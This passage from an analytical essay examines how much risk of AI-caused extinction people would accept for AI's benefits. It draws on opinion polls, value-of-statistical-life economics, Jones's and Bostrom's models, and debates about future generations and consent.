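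The two organisations' results differed much more on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, compared with an estimated 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and Elsey and Moss had offered more gradations between good and harm, but they still found the discrepancy hard to explain. Support for a pause varied less, which is some reason to trust it. Even so, Elsey and Moss worried that some answers on such an unfamiliar subject were pseudo-opinions, views people give only because they are asked.

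Party politics may now make these polls even harder to interpret. Elsey and Moss found no difference by party in support for a pause. Labow reports that in September 2026, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. The questions differ, but by then a Republican president had also come out against slowing down. Some Republicans who say the pace is fine may be expressing loyalty to him, so a party gap in the answers may not reflect a gap in p*.

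### What else was on the list

Many people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It matters most when respondents judge each proposal separately. In the Bryson Gillette survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, and even more supported regulating AI like software, so at least three in ten must have supported both. It seems more likely that many were approving of anything that sounded responsible than that they wanted first one policy and then the other.

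The answers of people who work in AI or machine learning are even harder to reconcile. More than half supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

Pollsters can reduce acquiescence by making people choose between options, but the result then depends on which options they offer. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause when asked about it on its own. A year later, only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents picked a stop from a list that also included slowing down. Opinion may have changed, and the samples differed. But there is no sign that Americans became less worried about AI during that year, and Quinnipiac's condition for ending the stop was, if anything, easier to meet. Most of the apparent support for a pause probably comes from people who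 would prefer something milder.

A question that offers only slower or faster progress also forces people who are content with the present pace to choose one. In a 2025 Axios and Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% favoured rapid advance. In the AP-NORC poll, which had a middle answer, 27% said the pace was about right.

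*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose speed, almost exactly the same split that Axios and Harris got without naming China.

That makes a large effect look unlikely, but the comparison is rough. Fox News interviewed registered voters several months later, and its careful option mentioned risks to the United States, which may have appealed to the same patriotic feelings. A proper test would mention China to a random half of one sample. In the other polls, competition seems to be one of the weaker arguments for AI. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 60% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop AI as capable as a human expert, while 83% thought curing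 diseases was.

A poll can mention jobs or weapons in an earlier question instead of in the main one. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, asks whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The question listed just before that one raises the possibility that AI will help to develop biological or nuclear weapons or will blackmail its users. Respondents who answered in that order had these dangers in mind when they considered safety rules, but the survey had not mentioned what the rules might delay. Fox News routinely publishes its polls with a warning that "question wording and order can influence results".

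Lundgren and Tallberg avoided several of these problems with a choice experiment. Respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare. They then had to choose between two regulatory proposals, so they could not agree with both. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

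People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that did not, or roughly 56% to 44%. This gap understates the preference because both proposals in a pair sometimes had the same aim. If that happened in half of the pairs, people chose safety about 62% of the time in the rest. Even that split is much closer than the Fox News and Axios Harris results. The experiment concerned everyday and military uses of AI rather than extinction, so it does not measure what people would give up to avoid a catastrophe. But it suggests that people do prefer caution, though less strongly than two-option polls imply.

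The results by country also show why support for regulation is a poor guide to risk tolerance. China was among the three countries with the most support for regulating AI, but it was the only one of the seven where the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Many Chinese respondents evidently want rules for AI but do not want to give up much innovation to get them.

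### What a better question would include

To learn about p* from a question on pausing, pollsters would have to specify the parts of the inequality that respondents now assume for themselves. They would need to name the catastrophe and state its probability with and without the pause, how long the pause would last, whether other countries would join, and what the respondent would lose by waiting.

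Suppose a survey offered a ten-year pause, and respondents expected to lose a fifth of AI's benefits by waiting. One random group would read that the pause cuts the risk of human extinction by 4 percentage points, another by 1 point, and a third by 0.2 points. Dividing each reduction by a fifth shows that support would imply a p* below 20% in the first group, below 5% in the second and below 1% in the third. If support were 80%, 60% and 35%, pollsters could estimate that 35% of people have a p* below 1%, another 25% have one between 1% and 5%, and so on. If support were about 80% in all three groups, the size of the risk reduction would have made no difference, and the question would have measured attitudes to pausing in general.

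The hardest part of the question to get right is the sacrifice it asks respondents to accept. "Slower development" is unsuitable for the reasons above, and even a delay to new medicines is a small loss to someone who doubts that AI will produce any. A higher tax bill during the pause would be a loss to nearly everyone, including people who dislike AI. Pollsters could then see how many of the 86% who accept slower development would also accept a tax increase of, say, $500 a year.

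## Inferring the answer from the value people put on their lives

Few people can say what avoiding a 1% chance of extinction is worth to them, because nothing in their experience resembles it, but they do know what they would pay for a safer car. So economists can measure how people trade money for small amounts of safety, find a utility function that fits those choices, and compute the largest risk of catastrophe that a person with this function would accept for AI's benefits.

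The case for this method is that people are poor judges of tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, but they get plenty of practice with ordinary dangers and suffer the consequences when they misjudge them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley add what people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags to the evidence from wages. Someone who turns down a dangerous job has weighed the danger against a real salary, which a pollster can't expect of someone answering a question in half a minute. If the same preferences determine whether people would accept a risk from AI, an economist can use their job choices to infer how much of that risk they would accept.

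### From small risks to p*

With the utility of catastrophe set at zero, the formula for p* given earlier becomes

p* = gain / (utility now + gain)

where the gain is the amount by which AI would raise a person's utility if it went well. Both quantities must be in the same unit. A convenient unit is the worth of her whole lifetime's consumption if she valued every dollar of it as she values one extra dollar today. Giving up 1% of her consumption for life then costs her about 0.01 units. Suppose she would pay exactly that much to remove a 0.1% risk of dying now. A thousandth of her utility must be worth 0.01 units, so her utility now is 10. In money terms, her life is worth ten times her lifetime consumption. The value of a statistical life (VSL) supplies this number for the average person.

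No everyday choice supplies the gain, because nobody has chosen between today's income and one many times larger at the risk of death. Economists usually assume a curve with a single parameter, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ%. If AI multiplies consumption by k, then

gain = ln k, when γ = 1

gain = (1 − k^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1), for any other γ

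With γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, so utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 units, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and no amount of wealth can add more than 1 unit in total. Suppose a coin toss would double a person's income for life on heads and cut it for life on tails. With log utility, she would accept the toss if the cut were no more than half. With γ = 2, she would accept it if the cut were no more than a third.

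If AI makes everyone 50 times richer, the gain under log utility is ln 50, or 3.9, and p* is 3.9/13.9, about 28%. With γ = 2, the gain is 0.98 and p* is 0.98/10.98, about 9%. The table also shows results for other values of γ and for a life worth six times lifetime consumption, which is closer to American estimates.

| Coefficient (γ) | Gain from 50 times the consumption | p* if life is worth 10 times consumption | p* if life is worth 6 times consumption | p* for unlimited wealth (life worth 10 times) |
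|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 55% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 (log) | 3.9 | 28% | 39% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 15% | 22% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 5% |

The last column shows why it matters whether utility is bounded. When γ is above 1, p* cannot exceed 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × the value of life), however rich AI makes people. At γ = 2, a 50-fold gain provides 98% of the utility that more wealth could ever add, so whether AI makes people 50 or 5,000 times richer makes little difference to p*. When γ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and a person would accept any risk short of certain death for enough wealth.

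### Jones's two models of the gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year of life worth $250,000. That is about six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000.

In the first model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones describes the 1% as "completely made up" and uses it only to show how the trade-off works. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and growth stops when the AI is switched off. One more year of AI is worth having as long as

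annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At 1% and 10%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. It starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Under log utility it rises by the logarithm of consumption, so the planner keeps going until that logarithm has risen by 4, which takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

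With γ = 2, the value of life rises linearly with consumption and reaches ten once people are 57% richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on, even under log utility, because the first year's risk (2% × 6 = 12%) outweighs 10% growth.

The second model is the Oppenheimer Question, with 2% annual growth if the planner refuses. Jones calls the planner's p* the cutoff. He also computes it for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

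| Coefficient (γ) | Years the planner runs AI, first model | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk taken | Cutoff for 10% growth, second model | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones used γ = 1.01 for the second model's first row. If γ were exactly 1, the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 100%, which he calls unappealing and a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

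These figures differ from the illustration's 28% and 9%, although the formula is the same. Jones uses a lower value of life, which raises p* to 4/(6 + 4), or 40%, for a 55-fold gain under log utility. His first planner accepts only 33% because a planner who can stop at any time does so when the next year is no longer worth its risk, well before the whole gamble becomes a bad one. With γ = 2, the planner stops so early that nobody gets 50 times richer. Becoming that rich would take 39 years and carry a 32% risk, more than twice the 14% that such a planner would accept for the full gain.

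In the second model, the difference comes from what happens without AI. The illustration compares 50-fold wealth with no growth, while Jones's planner can refuse AI and still have 2% growth, which eventually makes people rich. With γ = 2 and infinite wealth on offer, the formula caps the acceptable risk at 1/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth provides half the benefit of that wealth anyway, so the cutoff falls to 7.1%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, makes a similar change to the first model and also spreads the risk over time. With utility close to logarithmic, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

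All of these cutoffs leave out longer lives, which raise them a great deal.

With γ = 2, the formula also predicts that people who consume less should accept more risk from AI. Based on Jones's value of life for the average American, p* for a 50-fold gain is 14% for someone with average consumption, 28% for someone with half the average, and 7% for someone with twice the average. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more risk than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more than the average person does.

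### Why the value of life has to come from data

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question Jones does in his second model and get far more extreme answers. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would tolerate a 45% risk of extinction under log utility, 0.28% with γ = 1.5, and about 0.001% with γ = 2. (Their text gives 0.0028% for γ = 1.5, but their results table shows 0.28%.) They prefer γ above 1, and conclude that almost no extinction risk is worth taking.

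Curvature explains only part of this. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of subsistence instead of fitting their utility function to the VSL. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Under log utility, this makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption, which is reasonable. The multiple rises to about 430 with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2, which puts a year of life at well over a billion dollars. People's choices of jobs and cars imply far lower values. Putting Jones's value of six into the same calculation gives cutoffs of about 16% and 8%.

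Evidence from everyday choices therefore matters in these models, because without it, a seemingly minor decision about where to set zero on the utility scale can change the acceptable risk by a factor of several thousand.

### What it would be worth paying to reduce the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI will be built and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. It uses the same value of life to calculate willingness to pay rather than p*. That value implies that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year for two decades, if the spending removed the whole risk.

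Jones checks this against the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so similar spending might make sense. But at the Covid rate, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth about 13% of one year's GDP, or $11,000 per person, a ninth of the figure based on the VSL. The pandemic also killed 1.3 million Americans despite the precautions, so giving up 4% of GDP did not remove all of the 0.3% risk, and it is unclear how much it did remove. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that the deaths and the costs were visible in the pandemic, while both are speculative for AI. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

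His model therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and devoting one full year's GDP to the problem would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
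|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also drew the uncertain numbers at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws because the risk was very small or the money did too little to reduce it. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

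The baseline result is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person, and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to arise because the model includes the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If it subtracts all ten years, the best baseline spending falls to zero, and the 29.5% in the last row falls to about 5%.

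This does not show that safety spending is a waste, because Jones's baseline assumes that money buys very little safety. In it, spending a year's entire national output cuts the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley assume that money buys much more. They propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing the US government up to $400 billion, and judge that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline, the same sum would reduce risk by less than a twentieth as much.

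They calculate that a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the programme would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive, so the programme would pay for itself even if only their benefits were counted.

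The assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points deserves the most doubt. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, since the programme need only prevent a catastrophe in one out of 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence. They may well be right, but this is a judgment about policy and technology that wage data can't confirm.

### How curved is utility?

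For a 50-fold gain and a life worth ten times consumption, p* is 55% with γ = 0.5 and 5% with γ = 3. A critic can fairly say that, with a range this wide, the answer comes from the economist's choice of γ and not from anybody's behaviour.

Economists reply that γ can be estimated too. Growiec and Prettner cite several studies of individuals, most of which estimate it to be above 1. But these studies concern how people spread consumption over time or handle financial risk, and Growiec and Prettner warn that the same value may not apply to attitudes to extinction.

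Lashkari points to evidence that is closer to the question. If extra money loses its value quickly, richer people should put a much higher price on their safety. The formula is

percentage rise in the VSL when income rises by 1% = γ + 1 / (value of life)

where the value of life is again in multiples of consumption. Studies put the rise at 0.5% to 1%. With a value of life of six, the second term is about 0.17, so γ lies between roughly 0.3 and 0.8. That is below log utility, in the range where utility has no upper limit. In the illustration, p* would then be between 37% and 67%.

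The method's cautious results depend on γ being 2 or 3, but the case for those values rests on other kinds of choices and on distaste for what lower values imply. The data that measure how people trade money against risks to their lives imply that they would gamble heavily for great wealth. However, these studies only compare people at incomes that already exist. The American average is around 50 times the level in the poorest countries, so there is some evidence about 50-fold differences below that average but none about 50-fold differences above it. A curve that fits everyone now alive could flatten completely at five times the American average, and no existing data would reveal it.

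Survey answers are also hard to explain by curvature alone. With the illustration's other numbers unchanged, γ would have to be about 11 to bring p* down to 1%, the risk that half of the Australian respondents refused. A person with that γ would turn down a coin toss that doubled her income for life on heads but cut it by more than 7% on tails. The Australians were considering different benefits, but if their answers reflect real preferences, something other than the declining value of extra money probably explains them.

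### From one in 10,000 to one in ten

Researchers usually estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from changes in the annual risk of death of around 1 in 10,000. Applying the result to a 10% risk means extrapolating to a risk a thousand times larger.

In theory, measuring a person's utility from being alive once should be enough, because it is the same whichever risk she faces. In the model, the amount she would give up to avoid a risk also does not rise in proportion to the risk. In the illustration, a person with log utility would give up 9.5% of her lifetime consumption to avoid a 1% risk, but 63%, rather than 95%, to avoid a 10% risk.

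But this works only if people weigh risks in proportion to their probability. If workers treat a 1-in-10,000 risk as if it were 2 in 10,000, they will demand twice as much extra pay for it, and an economist who uses the official accident rate will conclude that life is worth ten times consumption when it is worth five. Under log utility, the true p* would then be 44%, not 28%. If workers ignore small risks, the economist will instead underestimate the value of life and overestimate p*. Otway and Cohen's complaint about Starr's accident statistics applies here too, since wages reflect the dangers workers perceive.

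Estimates of p* depend on this much more than Shulman and Thornley's calculation does. Their programme costs about $1,200 per American and changes each person's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, which is fairly close to the changes researchers have studied. Their calculation doesn't depend on what anyone would do if offered infinite wealth. Everyday choices are therefore better evidence that some extra safety is worth buying than evidence of the largest risk worth taking.

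### Who counts

Jones's baseline for spending is deliberately selfish and puts no value on people not yet born. To include them, he adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The wage data don't support either number, and he acknowledges that choosing them raises difficult philosophical questions.

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their main argument because many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. A policy based on that idea could also require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which voters would not accept. Leaving future generations out is cautious in an argument for safety spending, since including them would only strengthen the case.

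Leaving out future people can make p* too high. If counting them triples the loss from a catastrophe but their gains from AI are ignored, p* in the illustration falls from 28% to about 12% under log utility, and from 9% to 3% with γ = 2. If they would gain from AI in the same proportion as everyone else, p* does not change. Jones's second model includes later generations but discounts them. When γ is above 1, the cutoff for infinite wealth falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because the planner is risking an endless future for a limited gain.

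Wages don't show how people value shared risks either, for the reason given earlier. Lashkari asks whether extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks for evidence in what governments spend on stopping asteroids. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That saves roughly 4,000 lives on average, at a cost of at most $750,000 each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

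Chevalier's estimate rests on rough guesses, including that the programme halved the risk, and it would be a mistake to read the low figure as the public's true value of survival. Valuing a life at a tenth as much would raise p* in the illustration to 80% under log utility and to about 50% with γ = 2, so low government spending on asteroid defence would become a reason to accept more risk from AI. Chevalier suggests, more plausibly, that spending is low because voters find it hard to judge such small probabilities and because each country can leave the expense to others. She cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought the agency should not do it.

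## Trading the risk of catastrophe against deaths that AI could prevent

In economic models, the acceptable level of risk depends largely on how quickly extra wealth is assumed to lose value as people get richer. But if the main benefit of advanced AI is medical, researchers can leave wealth out and compare the deaths AI could cause with the deaths it could prevent.

Comparing expected deaths can favour developing AI even when the risk of catastrophe is high. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that around 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive means 82 million expected deaths, about as many as ordinary causes produce in 16 months. If AI medicine could prevent most deaths from ordinary causes, a society that permanently gave up AI to avoid a 1% risk would lose far more of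 its members than it saved.

With a common unit, people also don't have to put a price on their own survival, and their answers don't depend on how much they can afford to pay.

### How a risk-risk question works

In *Pricing Environmental Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) studied how bad people consider severe chronic bronchitis compared with dying in a car accident. They recruited 389 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. A computer program first taught the shoppers about the disease, whose effects range from breathlessness to needing a portable oxygen tank. The shoppers then chose between two places to live, both described as safer than their current home so that they would consider moving.

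In Area A, 75 people in 100,000 developed chronic bronchitis each year and 15 died in car accidents. In Area B, the figures were 55 and 19. If a respondent chose B, the program raised B's bronchitis risk. If she chose A, it lowered the number of road deaths in B. She then chose again, and this continued until she found the two areas equally good.

Suppose she reaches that point when B's bronchitis figure is 65. Moving from A to B then means ten fewer cases of bronchitis and four more road deaths per 100,000 people, so she considers a case of bronchitis 40% as bad as a death. Having bronchitis is then as bad to her as a gamble with a 40% chance of death and a 60% chance of good health.

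The median answer was 0.32 and the mean was 0.68. About a fifth of respondents rated bronchitis worse than death. Some may have really believed this, since the program described a very severe form of the disease. Others may have thought they drove better than average and so faced a lower accident risk than the one stated.

Viscusi and colleagues argue that these questions are easier than questions about money, but did not formally test this. When researchers offer money, some people give alarmed answers because they can't imagine accepting a greater risk of serious illness for any sum. General caution about gambling should also affect answers to these questions less, because both options are gambles.

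As a check, Viscusi and colleagues also asked about money. The median respondent valued avoiding a case of bronchitis at $457,000 and avoiding a road death at $2.29 million. Multiplying the second figure by the 0.32 ratio gives $733,000 for bronchitis, 60% more than the direct answer. They considered their results consistent, and medians don't have to multiply exactly, but the agreement is only rough.

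More seriously, 26% of the shoppers failed at least one consistency check in the risk-risk questions. Some still preferred one area after the other area had become safer on one risk and equally safe on the second. In *The Effect of Information on Health Risk Valuations*, Krupnick and Cropper (1992) reanalysed one version of the questionnaire, including its money questions, and found that 64% of those who took it gave at least one inconsistent answer.

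They also gave the questionnaire to people around Washington, DC, who had a relative with chronic lung disease. These relatives would give up more income than the shoppers would to avoid bronchitis, but they traded it against road deaths at about the same rate. This suggests that risk-risk answers are more stable than answers about income, though answers within each group varied so much that a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. A smaller share of the relatives (45%) gave inconsistent answers, perhaps because they took the survey in a quiet room and were paid $25.

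Researchers who adapt this method to AI should be careful about which answers they discard. Viscusi and colleagues excluded respondents who kept choosing the same area until the last question, because the program could not calculate a rate for them. In a survey about AI, someone who refuses every risk of catastrophe would show the same pattern. Her p* may really be zero, and excluding her would make the public seem more tolerant of risk than it is.

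### Living to 1,400

Bostrom doesn't survey anyone. He calculates when building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lengthen the lives of people now alive. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy when

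(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or when p, the risk of extinction, is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%. The formula is the same one that gave a p* of 33% for the woman with 40 years left who stood to gain 20 more.

Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. But he has told a critic that calling 97% an acceptable risk could be highly misleading, because the simple model leaves out so much that matters. The paper's own table of these cutoffs is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages this misreading.

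People may value their 900th year of life less than the coming year, which this calculation omits. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, although someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, a life 35 times as long is only 5.9 times as valuable, and p* falls to 1 − 1/5.9, or 83%. Studies of how people value length of life suggest that the value of extra years declines more slowly than this. Bostrom raises the number of years to the power 0.74, compared with 0.5 for the square root, which gives a p* of 93%.

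Discounting matters more. At 3% a year, a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year today, and an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years. The table applies his formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching, and includes a smaller gain of 20 years for comparison.

| How the person values future years | p* for a 1,400-year life | p* for 20 more years |
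|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years count for less (power 0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| Extra years count for much less (square root) | 83% | 18% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discounting and power 0.74 | 35% | 11% |
| 3% discounting, but life after AI is twice as good | 72% | 58% |

Evidence about the value of ordinary lifespans can't show which row is right for a 1,400-year life, since nobody has had to choose whether to live for centuries. The last column is less speculative, and even its lowest figure, 11%, is far above the 1% risk that half of the Australians refused.

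### When waiting makes AI safer

The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, because safety researchers may reduce the risk while everyone waits. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting has a cost, because people with an average of 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year and missing the benefits. In the version without discounting, another year's wait is worthwhile roughly as long as

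yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe > yearly chance of dying × chance that AI goes well

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting the first year removes about 5 percentage points of risk, and the loss from waiting is only 2.5% × 50%, or 1.25 points, so people should wait. Once the risk reaches 19%, waiting another year would remove less than 2 points of risk, which is slightly less than the loss from waiting.

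| Yearly cut in the risk, as a share of its current level | Risk at which to launch | The same with 3% discounting | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | The same with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 9 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 4 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

These launch risks differ from the p* defined earlier, because the alternative to launching now is a safer launch later, rather than a life without AI. A person might accept a 97% risk if refusing meant never having AI, but turn down a 20% risk if waiting a year would lower it to 18%.

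Long waits make sense in the model only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Bostrom also considers the case where safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. If researchers can also test the system, the best plan depends on the results, with a longer pause after failed tests.

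He warns that none of this is a policy recommendation. No one controls the timing of AI, although the model assumes someone does, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

### Longer lives in Jones's model

Jones reaches a similar conclusion about medicine using a model that includes money. In an extension of his Oppenheimer Question, AI speeds up growth and also cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

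| Coefficient (γ) | Cutoff for 10% growth alone | Cutoff for 10% growth and half the mortality | Cutoff for infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, nearly all of the higher cutoff comes from longer lives. At Jones's 1% discount rate, a life with 1% yearly mortality has a present value of 50 years, and one with 0.5% mortality has a present value of 67. That gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%. The cutoff is 29% if γ is 2 and 26.5% if γ is 3, so the choice between them matters much less once AI saves lives.

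Caring more about the future can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on whether AI improves medicine. If γ is 2 and AI could make consumption infinite, a much lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% when mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% when mortality halves. It rises because the planner counts later generations, who would also live longer.

The 91% figure depends on assuming that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within two centuries, AI would lengthen lives only for the generations born before then, while extinction would still prevent all later generations from existing. Counting future people would then be a reason for caution.

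### Other ways to live longer

The same assumption weakens Bostrom's simple model, where people who refuse superintelligence live another 40 years and die. If they instead have some chance, q, of getting the same 1,400-year life by another route, the cutoff becomes 97% × (1 − q), which is 87% when q is 10% and 49% when q is 50%. Readers of the paper have suggested several such routes, including medical research with narrower AI systems and preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them.

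Bostrom says that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine could justify a much longer wait for AI. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for safer AI would involve fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. One critic objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so the main results don't reflect it. Replying to another reader, who had argued for brain preservation, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far. He also thought few people would choose brain preservation even if it worked.

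The critics have the stronger case here. Slow progress in the past is a reason to give q a low value, but the model in effect sets it to zero. AI may also speed up medical research well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### People not yet born

Bostrom limits the analysis to the interests of people alive today. He presents this as one of several moral perspectives and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. In discussion, he added that he would not endorse this perspective as the whole truth.

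Some critics reply that even an analysis of existing people's interests should include their concern for those who come after them. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says he cares about future generations, so the calculation leaves out part of what he wants. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care less about future generations and still care about them.

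A modest concern for later generations can delay the launch considerably. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. People who care only about their own years should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, as one reader of the paper proposed, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%. The launch date therefore depends heavily on whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, which this calculation doesn't settle.

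### Consent

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, where the surgeon asks the patient before operating. In this case, a single operation would affect eight billion patients. Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks goes too far.

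He also doubts that ordinary people would accept the trade. He guesses that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would take for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that they would refuse even a 1% risk. He offers no survey evidence, and his guess fits the Australian results only loosely, since about half of those respondents did not refuse a 1% risk for a much smaller gain.

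When a reader raised similar concerns, Bostrom replied that the processes that determine the outcome will probably not be fully legitimate, so it is more useful to ask how people can influence them. This may be a realistic forecast, but it is no reason to ignore what people would agree to. Another reader objected that the simple model treats a 97% chance of everyone dying as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest very long lives. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected deaths are equal. If so, we cannot judge which risks are acceptable by the number of years gained alone.

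### Differences by age and health

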